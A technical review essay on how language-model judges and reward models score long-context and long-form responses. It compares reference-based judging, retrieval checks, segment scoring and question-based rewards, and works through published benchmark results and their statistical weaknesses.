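The effect on factual accuracy is less clear. In a separate check of 260 questions, the share of supported facts in Llama's responses rose from 91.9% to 92.9% after training, while the average number of facts per response rose from 21.8 to 32.9. These averages imply roughly 1.8 unsupported facts per response before training and 2.3 after. For GLM-4-9B, the same estimate rose from about 1.6 to 1.8. The responses became more complete and slightly more precise, but each one probably contained more false statements.

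### Checking against the reference or the document

Checking against a reference takes much less compute. The table below uses the earlier example of the 100,000-token lease and sixteen candidates. For LongReward, we assume that each candidate contains ten 50-token statements and that the extracts for completeness total 1,000 tokens. The table excludes instructions, examples and the retriever's compute.

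| Method | Tokens read |
|---|---:|
| Verifier and judge, existing reference | 30,400 |
| Verifier and judge, model writes the reference | 130,450 |
| LongReward, same extracts for all candidates | 262,850 |
| LongReward, new extracts for each candidate | 1,781,600 |

The extracts depend only on the query and the document, so a developer can reuse them for every candidate. Without reuse, LongReward reads more tokens than a judge that rereads the lease for each candidate. It also makes about 39 language model calls per candidate, which fits the paper's estimate of tens of calls for each question and answer.

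The two approaches miss different evidence. A verifier given only the reference can't find anything the reference leaves out. Retrieval can search the whole lease, but it may return the wrong passages, and some claims can't be verified from any single passage. For example, "There are no other exceptions" could be true, but no five passages from the lease can establish it.

Claims that draw on distant parts of a document are also hard to check. Godbole and Jia had a 7-billion-parameter checker read long texts in 500-token pieces, accepting a claim if any one piece supported it. The checker was noticeably more likely to reject a claim it had accepted with the full text when the claim's wording was spread over several pieces. LongReward shows the judge all five passages together, which should help if the retriever has found both relevant clauses.

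Retrieval is clearly better than the reference alone for checking true additions. A search for candidate C's exception has a good chance of finding the schedule, because the claim and the schedule both mention a sale of the building. If C had invented the exception, the search would find no such passage, leaving the claim unsupported. A verifier with only the reference would give C the same result whether the exception was real or invented.

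A developer could combine the two methods by checking every claim against the reference first, then searching the document only for claims that the reference contradicts or doesn't cover. Searching for contradicted claims can show that the candidate is right and the reference is wrong. If three claims per candidate need a search, the searches add about 33,000 tokens across the sixteen candidates, and the total is about 64,000 if a reference already exists. That is roughly a quarter of LongReward's total with shared extracts.

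This combination still depends on the verifier's first decision. If the verifier mistakes B's near-copy for a match with the reference, it won't search the lease for the correct month. It would also miss an error shared by the candidate and the reference, for the same reason.

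## When leaving out the document preserves the preference

After the verifier removes some of the wrong candidates, the judge still has to rank the rest as an ideal judge with complete mastery of the document would. For a fixed query, document and reference, the ideal score $r$ and the three-part score $s$ depend only on the candidate $y$. The question is how far apart $r(y)$ and $s(y)$ can be before the ranking changes.

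### The margin condition

The answer takes a few lines of algebra, which don't come from *S2L-RM* or any other work cited here. Suppose $s(y)$ differs from $r(y)$ by at most $e$ for each candidate, and the ideal judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by a margin $m=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$. At worst, the three-part score is $e$ too low for $y_1$ and $e$ too high for $y_2$, so

$$s(y_1)-s(y_2)\ \ge\ m-2e.$$

The order is therefore safe whenever $m>2e$.

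If the ideal scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the margin is 0.6. In the worst case, the better candidate still wins by 1.75 to 1.65 with $e=0.25$, but loses by 1.65 to 1.75 with $e=0.35$. The worst case may not happen. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, the judge will order this pair correctly about 89% of the time.

An error that affects both candidates equally does no harm. Write $s(y_i)=r(y_i)+b+u_i$, where $b$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is whatever error is left. Then

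$$s(y_1)-s(y_2)=m+u_1-u_2,$$

and $b$ has disappeared, so $e$ only has to bound the $u_i$. Partly shared errors help too: if the errors in the normal example have a correlation of 0.8, the judge gets the order right 99.7% of the time instead of 89%.

There is some reason for optimism, because all the candidates for a query share the same reference and judge, so errors that affect them equally cancel when they are compared. The remaining errors come from whatever the candidates disagree about.

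The same bound applies to best-of-N selection, where the candidate with the highest three-part score is at most $2e$ worse than the best one if every error is at most $e$. Plain DPO has no such limit, since it gives a mislabelled pair full weight even if the two responses are nearly equal. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as Shi and colleagues did, makes wide margins more likely.

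The factual filter lowers $e$ by removing candidates that the judge is likely to misjudge. But it also makes pairs of one correct and one incorrect response rarer, and those pairs have the widest margins.

### A bound on the long-context loss

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, prove a related result about training. Their method trains a policy for long documents largely through preferences over short inputs. It rests on the *redundancy hypothesis*, which is that a given task needs only part of a long text and the model can ignore the rest. The *compression rate* is the share of the document's information that the task needs. It is below 100% for most questions, and exactly 100% for translation, since a translator can't skip anything. (A high rate means that little compression is possible.)

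Let $x_{\text{long}}$ be the instruction with the whole document, and $x_{\text{short}}$ the instruction with only the relevant passages. Assumption 1 is that irrelevant text never makes the better response easier to recognise:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x_{\text{long}})\ \le\ p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x_{\text{short}}),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The assumption makes sense only with the better response listed first. If it held in both directions, the two probabilities would have to be equal.

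Theorem 1 covers any convex loss that satisfies a mild technical condition. For the logarithmic loss used in DPO, it becomes

$$L_{\text{long}}\ \le\ \tfrac13 L_{\text{short}}+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_{\text{short}},y)-r(x_{\text{long}},y)\big|+\tfrac23\log\!\big(1+e^{\eta\gamma}\big).$$

- $L_{\text{long}}$ is the average of $-\log\sigma\big(\eta[r(x_{\text{long}},y_c)-r(x_{\text{long}},y_r)-\gamma]\big)$ over the preference pairs. The number $\eta$ scales the score differences, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response has to win (zero in DPO).
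- $L_{\text{short}}$ is the same kind of average with the short input, but with $3\eta$ in place of $\eta$ and $\gamma/3$ in place of $\gamma$.
- The expectation is the average gap between the scores that a response gets with the short input and with the long one. Both scores come from the model in training, not from an ideal judge.
- The final term is a constant, about 0.46 when $\gamma=0$.

The proof starts by splitting the long-context margin into three differences:

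$$\big[r(x_{\text{long}},y_c)-r(x_{\text{short}},y_c)\big]+\big[r(x_{\text{short}},y_c)-r(x_{\text{short}},y_r)\big]+\big[r(x_{\text{short}},y_r)-r(x_{\text{long}},y_r)\big].$$

The middle bracket is the short-context margin, and the outer two are the changes in each response's score. The loss is convex, so its value at the sum of the three brackets is at most the average of its values at three times each bracket. Under Assumption 1, Sun and colleagues can then replace the long-context preference probabilities with short-context ones when averaging over pairs.

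This is the same split as in the margin condition, but the theorem takes the absolute value of each change in score. A shared error therefore raises the bound, even though it cancels in the comparison. The constant also makes the bound loose. If the short and long scores were identical, the two losses would also be identical at the same settings, but the bound would still be at least 0.46. For comparison, a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69. The theorem is therefore more useful for deciding what to train than for guaranteeing accuracy.

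### Testing the training method and Assumption 1

The training objective follows from the bound. It has one term for preferences over short inputs and another that pushes the scores for short and long inputs closer together. In practice, Sun and colleagues apply the second term only to chosen responses, since a rejected response, such as "No answer", may not use the text.

They took questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. The short inputs contained only the relevant documents, about 1,100 tokens, and the long inputs added unrelated ones to reach about 7,500. For each question, the model wrote 32 responses from the short input, which they sorted into chosen and rejected by checking for the gold answer. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on question answering from RULER, a synthetic long-context test. ORPO is similar to DPO but doesn't need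 a frozen copy of the model.

| Training | DPO, average | DPO, 32K tokens | ORPO, average | ORPO, 32K tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.0 | 34.6 | 44.0 | 34.6 |
| Short inputs only | 56.6 | 46.9 | 57.1 | 46.6 |
| Long inputs only | 62.2 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| SoLoPO | 62.8 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 57.3 |

Preferences over short inputs account for much of the improvement, but bringing the scores on short and long inputs closer together adds another 6 to 8 points on average. So a model that learns to tell good responses from bad on short inputs doesn't fully transfer that ability to long ones. With DPO, SoLoPO's advantage over ordinary training on long inputs is only 0.6 points on average and comes from the longest tests. I would not put much weight on the larger gain claimed for ORPO on LongBench, because the two ORPO baselines have exactly the same scores as plain fine-tuning on all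 six datasets, which looks like a copying error.

Sun and colleagues tested Assumption 1 directly in an appendix. No ideal reward model exists, so they used in its place a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained with DPO on 1,000-token inputs. They sampled pairs of responses from 4,000-token inputs, lengthened the inputs with irrelevant text, and checked whether the model's probability for the better response fell or stayed the same. It did so for 80.6% of the pairs at 8,000 tokens, 86.4% at 12,000, and between 94% and 96% from 24,000 to 32,000.

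The appendix doesn't give the number of pairs, but all seven percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 103. If the sample was 103 pairs, the assumption failed for 20 of them at 8,000 tokens, and the 80.6% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The researchers also chose a scorer that irrelevant text would easily disturb. The test is good evidence that padding hurts a weak scorer. An ideal judge would ignore the padding, so the two probabilities would be equal.

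More importantly for a judge without the document, these percentages don't measure agreement. The assumption holds when a probability falls from 90% to 60%, which keeps the order, but also when it falls from 90% to 40%, which reverses it. The number of reversals would have been more informative.

### Why the theorem does not cover a reference response

The short input in *SoLoPO* contains the relevant passages but no reference response. In the lease example, it would include both the termination clause and the schedule with the exception for a sale of the building, so a judge could check candidate C's extra claim. A reference response condenses those passages further, and its writer may have left out the exception. The theorem does not bound the error from such an omission.

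As in *LongPO*, the relevant passages are also known in advance. Here the long inputs consist of relevant documents with unrelated ones added.

Even with the right passages, Theorem 1 bounds only the average loss, so it does not guarantee that every pair is in the right order. Suppose nine pairs have a loss of 0.05 and a tenth has a loss of 2.0. The average is low, about 0.25, but the tenth pair is in the wrong order, because with $\gamma=0$ any loss above 0.69 means that the rejected response has the higher score.

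### Conditions for the three-part input

As in the example of the two leases, different documents can produce the same three-part input. The input still contains enough information to order the candidates correctly if the ideal judge would prefer the same candidate under every possible document for which the reference would be a correct response to the query.

Four conditions follow from that requirement and the way some judges use the reference. Like the margin condition, they are derivations, not results from *S2L-RM*.

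1. The reference is correct wherever its content affects the comparison.
2. The reference contains the facts that separate the candidates.
3. The judge can see any remaining differences in quality without the document.
4. If the judge compares each candidate with the reference, the resulting order agrees with a direct comparison of the candidates.

The wrong month discussed earlier makes the judge prefer the wrong candidate, but an error in the reference is harmless if it affects both candidates equally. Suppose the lease requires a payment of two months' rent and both candidates correctly give that figure, but the reference gives three. The judge marks both down by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, although a strict verifier might already have excluded them both.

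**The reference may omit a fact that the judge needs.** Candidate C's exception is one example. Another is a question with several valid answers, such as "Name one risk that the company describes in its annual report." The reference might name currency movements. One candidate names dependence on a single supplier, which is in the report, and another names cyberattacks, which is not. The reference is correct, but both candidates differ from it, so the judge can't use it to tell which one is right. A reference that listed every risk in the report would solve this, provided the judge knew that the list was complete.

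A reference is an even worse substitute for the document in translation. A translation is about as long as its source, so a reference that covers the whole novel doesn't shorten the judge's input. A reference for only the first chapter is short, but useless if the candidates differ in the twelfth. Even a full translation shows only one valid choice at each point. The Spanish *su hermano* can mean "his brother" or "her brother", and if the novel leaves this open, a judge might penalise "her brother" because the reference has "his".

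Sometimes only the document shows which of two responses is better. Suppose the task is to summarise an annual report, and the reference covers five developments in a sentence each, including a lawsuit. Two candidates get all five right, but one spends half its length on the lawsuit and the other gives it a single line. The reference confirms that the lawsuit exists but doesn't show how much it matters. The longer treatment is better if the report describes the lawsuit as a threat to the company's survival, and the shorter one is better if the report mentions it only in one footnote.

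**Inconsistent comparisons.** Let a judge compare responses on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and prefer whichever is better on at least two of the three. Its rankings of two candidates and the reference are:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Candidate 1 | Reference | Candidate 2 |
| Completeness | Reference | Candidate 2 | Candidate 1 |
| Clarity | Candidate 2 | Candidate 1 | Reference |

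Candidate 1 beats the reference on accuracy and clarity, and the reference beats candidate 2 on accuracy and completeness. Comparing each candidate with the reference therefore ranks candidate 1 first, but candidate 2 wins a direct comparison on completeness and clarity.

This judge has made no random error. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) acknowledges that cycles in AI preference labels can arise because responses have different strengths, although its theory assumes that most cycles come from noise. A list of scores can't reveal a cycle, because sorting candidates by their win probability against the reference always gives a ranking without cycles.

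### How often judges are inconsistent

Researchers usually measure inconsistency by the share of triples that form a cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges, both now old models, on instructions from AlpacaEval. Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, with repeated calls to reduce randomness. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, with the highest rate when the three models that wrote the responses were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9%, not far below the rate for coin flipping.

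AlpacaEval's fixed baseline model is much like the fixed reference in StepFun's reward. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The small gain suggests that a common baseline does little harm once results are averaged over many instructions. A reward model can't rely on this averaging because it has to order the responses to each prompt separately.

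Rates of cyclic preferences on longer texts vary with the judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences over long-form answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It classes some triples as untestable because their first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. If the percentages exclude those triples, they are higher than the other studies would report for the same behaviour.

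Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four mid-sized judges compare summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the criterion was coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. A high share of documents is expected even when cycles are rare, because eight summaries make 56 triples. At a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have a cycle if the cycles were spread at random. Mistral-Small is more worrying because its cycles are concentrated in particular documents. At its rate of 4.1%, a random spread would affect about 90% of documents, but only 50% had a cycle. In the worst one, 30.4% of the triples were cyclic.

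Cycle rates capture only part of the problem for a method like *S2L-RM*. A cycle through the reference requires one candidate to beat the reference and the other to lose to it, but a good reference will often beat both. Suppose the reference beats candidate 1 80% of the time and candidate 2 90% of the time, but candidate 2 beats candidate 1 in 60% of direct comparisons. Comparing each candidate with the reference then wrongly ranks candidate 1 higher, even though there is no cycle.

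*Strong stochastic transitivity* rules out this case as well. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, the reference beats candidate 2 in 90% of comparisons and candidate 2 usually beats candidate 1, so the reference should beat candidate 1 at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 80% of the time. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition.

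*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the requirement on several language models and datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, the violations were significantly larger than random noise around a single ordering would produce. Repeating each comparison many times would therefore not remove all the inconsistency. One of the datasets, Moral Machine, consists of moral dilemmas, and the violation rates may be quite different for factual answers with a reference in the prompt.

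One precaution is to use the reference to score all sixteen candidates, then compare the top three directly with the reference still in the prompt. Making these comparisons in both orders adds six judgments, for a total of 22, far fewer than comparing all sixteen pairwise would take.

### HELMET

The long-context benchmark *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) already uses a judge that doesn't see the document. For questions about a book or film script, GPT-4o is given the question, the correct answer and a model's response. It scores the response from 0 to 3 for correctness, and incoherent text gets zero. For summaries of novels and legal cases, the judge checks how many key points from a human-approved reference summary appear in the model's summary (recall) and how many of the model's sentences the reference summary supports (precision).

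The dataset has a short and a long reference summary for the legal cases. The key points come from the short one, and the long one is used to check precision. This is a sensible way to handle facts missing from a reference, because the short summary shows what a good answer must include and the long one supports more of the true details an answer might add.

Yen and colleagues checked the judge against people on ten summaries from each dataset, with five key points per summary. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

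| Dataset | Recall, κ | Precision, κ |
|---|---:|---:|
| ∞Bench Sum (novels) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Multi-LexSum (legal cases) | 0.72 | 0.83 |

If a summary contains half of the key points, a κ of 0.76 means that the person and GPT-4o agree on about 88% of them. With 50 key points per dataset, the margin of error on that 88% is about 9 points. Most disagreements concerned partial support, such as a key point that names a judge or a government department when the summary doesn't. GPT-4o tended to accept these key points, while people tended not to.

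These figures show that a language model can compare two short texts reliably, but not that the reference can replace the document, because the people did the same task as the judge. If a summary correctly describes a scene that the reference leaves out, both the person and GPT-4o will mark the sentence as unsupported. Their agreement will count towards κ, so the reference could omit half the novel without lowering it.

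Indirect evidence from the same paper is more encouraging. In one of the two summarisation tasks, a judge that had read none of the document gave GPT-4o's summaries higher scores when GPT-4o had read more of it. The average score rose from 13.6 when GPT-4o read up to 8,000 tokens to 32.9 when it read up to 128,000, while ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. But averaging over many documents can cancel out errors on single summaries. The scale for questions is also too coarse to rank good responses, since any two fluent responses that are fully correct and relevant tie.

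### The missing experiment

The most direct test would judge the same pairs with and without the document and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. None of the works cited here includes it. LongReward's experiment comes close, but its short-context reward model had no reference response. Long-RewardBench doesn't have the human labels this test needs, since its labels come from overlap with a reference answer.

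Labelers would have to read the document and choose a response before seeing the reference, or the reference's omissions would affect their labels. Each judge would then see every pair in three forms: with the document, with the reference, and with only the query. The query-only version is necessary because a judge might ignore the reference and still pick the preferred response fairly often by judging style.

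The test needs more pairs than LongReward's 464. Suppose that on 20% of the pairs, a judge is right with the document and wrong with the reference, or the reverse. Detecting a five-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would then take about 630 pairs. Results should also be reported separately for pairs where the reference contains the deciding fact and pairs where it doesn't. If most pairs are of the first kind, a judge could have high overall accuracy even if its verdicts on cases like candidate C's were close to random.

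## Scoring responses that are themselves long

Leaving out the document keeps the judge's input short only if the response is also short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of computer science surveys. The human-written surveys average 23,419 tokens, and those from one automatic system average 47,028. Even without the research papers that the surveys cover, a judge comparing one of each has to read about 70,000 tokens, which is more than Kev-4B's window of 65,536.

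The reference is also less useful for scoring long responses, because two good long texts rarely match point by point. If the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, the reference might describe a shipwreck, while an equally good response might describe his daughter leaving for the mainland. *SD-GRPO* (2026), a training method for models that describe images, compares each segment of a response with the corresponding segment of a reference. This works if both texts must have the same parts, such as one caption for each panel of an image. Stories don't have fixed parts, and research reports often don't either.

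### Long-form RewardBench

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. The benchmark has five subtasks: open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved text, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four, the judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Each mathematical reasoning item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one.

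| Judge | Type | Questions | Retrieved text | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
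| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter model's first place is doubtful. Its lead comes from a score of 87.5% on open-ended questions, where only one other model, from the same Skywork series, scored above 61.1%. If it had scored 60% on that subtask, its overall score would be about 71%.

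Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are much worse at judging long responses than short ones, but much of the apparent drop probably comes from the test format rather than the length. Their conclusion holds when the comparison is with the original RewardBench, where the 70-billion-parameter scalar model in the table scored 90.2%. On RewardBench 2, which also consists mostly of short responses but mostly uses the same best-of-four format as their test, that model scored 76.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3%.

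Generative judges did far worse when they scored each response separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 69.0% to 29.2%. They often gave the same score to several responses, and a tie with the best response counts as an error. *S2L-RM* could have the same problem with a generative judge, but would rarely have it with a scalar one.

Most of the labels come from language models. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen response was better than the other three. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, since it tests judges against labels from other judges. GPT-4o scored 60.9%, which suggests that reproducing the labels isn't easy even for a model that helped make them. The reasoning labels avoid the problem because they record whether the solution is correct.

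### Errors at different positions

To find out where judges overlook errors, Huang and colleagues took 100 of the prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or harmful content into one copy of a response, and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. They made one insertion per 1,000 tokens, and the full test has 7,200 pairs.

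GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as they became longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at either end. The scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 handled long responses much better, but it was more likely to catch an error near the end than near the beginning.

Huang and colleagues suggest that scalar models learn to focus on the later part of their input because both inputs in a preference pair begin with the same prompt. These models compute the score from their internal state at the end of the response, which could also contribute.

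One model of each type is too few to establish a general difference, and both are old, but a training experiment gives the comparison some support. The researchers divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both types of model on each group. The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. So a scalar model trained on short responses may not need retraining to judge responses of a few thousand tokens.

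A judge can recognise a planted error of this kind, such as a false statement about history or a dangerous instruction, by reading only the passage that contains it. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a judge notices contradictions between distant passages.

### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, which has longer responses (about 9,250 tokens on average) and human labels. Two of its six datasets contain research reports, and the other four cover scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews, and long solutions with a final answer to check. The researchers tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each judge with no aid, with a rubric (a list of criteria), with a reference, and with both.

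The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations exceeded 60%, and the mean was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between two responses.

On average, references seem to help most. Accuracy was 53.3% without help, 58.7% with a reference and 57.9% with both a reference and a rubric. The averages over the eight judges show that the gain is very uneven. Creative writing had no suitable references.

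| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking final answers | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| Medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – |

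Most of the reference's benefit comes from checking final answers, where the judge only has to compare the response's answer with the reference. Over the next five rows, a reference adds an average of 1.9 points and a rubric adds 3.3. A developer scoring long reports should try writing a good rubric before paying for full-length references.

The rubric's largest gain was on DeepResearch Bench, where judges used it to assess the same qualities that the human experts had scored. The experts' agreement with one another was 68.4%, so the judges may have little room to improve on their 70.8%, although the two figures may not be directly comparable.

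Some of the failures occur because the input exceeds the judge's context window. The four surveys on each topic total about 115,000 tokens, before any reference or rubric is added, and Chen and colleagues count an overflow as a wrong judgment. But a rubric is short, so overflow can't be the main reason that rubrics lowered accuracy on survey content.

Judges can also overrate a response because it contains a lot of material. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field for a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The response had about 12,000 tokens on software syntax and general background, and only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

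The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by response length and tested four of the stronger judges without help. Accuracy generally fell with length for RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the final answers, but not for creative writing. Some judges were also very sensitive to the order of the responses. When the researchers swapped the two creative texts, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position again for 78.7% of pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6.

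### Scoring segments

One way to make the comparison smaller is to score each paragraph or chapter separately and combine the scores. This can also help training, because a single score for a ten-part report doesn't show which part was weak. If the parts vary independently and by the same amount, each accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the total score.

Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, use segment scores to build preference pairs. Their method works as follows:

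1. Generate four possible continuations of the text so far, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
2. Have a judge rate each continuation from 1 to 5 on seven principles, and average the ratings.
3. Compare the continuations with a *memory pool*, a list of facts from the segments already chosen, and exclude any that contradict it.
4. Take the best remaining continuation as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one.
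5. Add facts from the preferred continuation to the memory pool, and repeat for up to four segments.

To check consistency, the method splits a continuation into 128-word passages and finds those most similar to each stored fact. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, then looks for contradictions. If a preferred continuation has an average rating of 2.5 or less, the policy rewrites it using the judge's criticisms.

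An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LongDPO scored 88.3 for quality on LongBench-Write, compared with 85.7 after plain DPO and 85.1 before either kind of training. On LongGenBench, which tests whether a model completes every part of a long writing task, its completion rate was 65.0% with plain DPO and 69.4% with LongDPO. Plain DPO on LongDPO's preference data reached 67.9%, so about two-thirds of the advantage came from better data rather than from training on one segment at a time.

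The evidence for the memory pool is weaker. Ping and colleagues tested it by having the trained Qwen model check claims against source texts, and accuracy was 73.7% with the memory pool and 72.3% without it. The difference is small, and checking claims is a different skill from keeping a long text consistent. People preferred the LongDPO models' texts to the original models' for consistency, by 61.7% to 21.6%, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory pool.

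*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses single paragraphs as the segments. A judge scores how well each paragraph fits its section title, follows from the earlier text and addresses the query, and the reward is the average of the three scores. The method raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and did better than training with one score per document. Gemini 2.5 Flash both provided the training rewards and judged the results, which could inflate the gain, although the methods ranked in the same order when a Qwen model judged them instead.

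Both methods show the judge all the earlier text along with each new segment, so the input keeps growing. For ten segments of 1,000 tokens, the judge reads 55,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 to read the finished text once. Leaving out the earlier text would keep every input short, but then the judge couldn't detect contradictions between segments.

### Good segments that contradict each other

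Suppose two models each write a five-chapter story about a lighthouse keeper, and a judge scores each chapter out of 10 without seeing the others. In the first story, chapter 2 says that the keeper's daughter drowned the previous winter, but in chapter 5 she rows out to the lighthouse and lights the lamp, with no explanation. The chapters are vivid and score 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9, for an average of 8.8. The second story is plainer but consistent, and all its chapters score 8. The first story therefore gets the higher average, though most readers would probably object to the daughter's return.

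A memory pool could prevent this. After chapter 2 it would contain "the daughter drowned last winter", and a check of chapter 5 should find the contradiction. But if chapter 2 only implies her death, by mentioning a small coat that nobody has taken down from its hook, the model that extracts the facts may not record it.

Averaging the scores can let an inconsistent story win even when the judge finds the contradiction. If the judge reduces chapter 5 to zero, the first story's average drops to 7.0 and it loses. But in a twenty-chapter story with the same 8.8 average, reducing one chapter from 9 to zero lowers the average only to 8.35, and the inconsistent story still wins. A serious contradiction needs a penalty on the whole story, or the method should exclude the text, as LongDPO does.

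Comparing the chapters in pairs would miss some errors. Suppose that in chapter 1 the supply boat comes only on Sundays, in chapter 3 a storm starts on a Monday, and in chapter 5 the boat arrives two days after the storm starts. Any two of these facts are compatible, but all three together are not. Pairwise comparison also requires reading each of the five chapters four times, which is more work than reading the whole story once.

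A consistency check can also reject good writing. If the keeper is lying about his daughter's death and the reader learns this only in the last chapter, a check that stops at chapter 4 would find only a contradiction. A judge that reads the complete story can recognise the twist.

### Questions in place of a reference text

A list of questions can replace a long reference. In ProxyReward, the method of Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,271 prompts that need long answers, with about 17 true-or-false questions for each. The judge reads a response and answers the questions from it. If $a_j$ is the expected answer to question $j$ and $\hat a_j$ is the judge's answer, the score for $l$ questions is

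$$S=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_j=a_j].$$

The last term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so $S$ is the share of matching answers. A response can organise its material in any way, as long as it contains the information.

Most of the expected answers are "true", so a judge that defaulted to "true" in uncertain cases would give even an empty response a high score. Responses from Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 50.7%, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

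Guo and colleagues then used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as DPO pairs. They tested the trained models on ProxyQA, a benchmark that also scores responses by the questions that can be answered from them.

| Model | Before training | Trained with a general judge | Trained with ProxyReward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 23.4 | 30.1 |

The general judge made both models worse. This may be because it barely distinguished between some responses, giving those from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B an average score of 99.0%. But the comparison favours ProxyReward, since the benchmark measures what the training rewarded, and doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting reports.

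A response also loses no points for poor organisation, repetition, or a false claim that no question covers. If an analysis of the annual report says on one page that freight costs rose and on another that they fell, the score depends on which statement the judge uses. The method hardly applies to fiction, because no list of facts belongs in every good story about a lighthouse keeper.

For a report based on a long document, a model could read the document once and write the questions from it. Seventeen questions of 20 tokens each take up 340 tokens, far fewer than a 10,000-token reference, but the judge would still have to read the whole candidate. ProxyReward instead generates its questions and answers without a source document, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these can contain the model's errors and biases.

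### Judging summaries of parts

The remaining option is to shorten the candidate. In an early example, OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised small sections, then summarised those summaries, until it had one for the entire book. Human labellers could evaluate its work quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books.

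Summarising in stages can greatly reduce how much a checker has to read. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and the model reduces every 2,000 tokens to 200. The 50 section summaries contain 10,000 tokens, which the model reduces to five summaries with a total of 1,000 tokens, and then to one. Anyone checking a single step reads at most 2,200 tokens. However, a detail reaches the final summary only if all three rounds keep it. If each round keeps it with a probability of 80%, this happens only 51% of the time.

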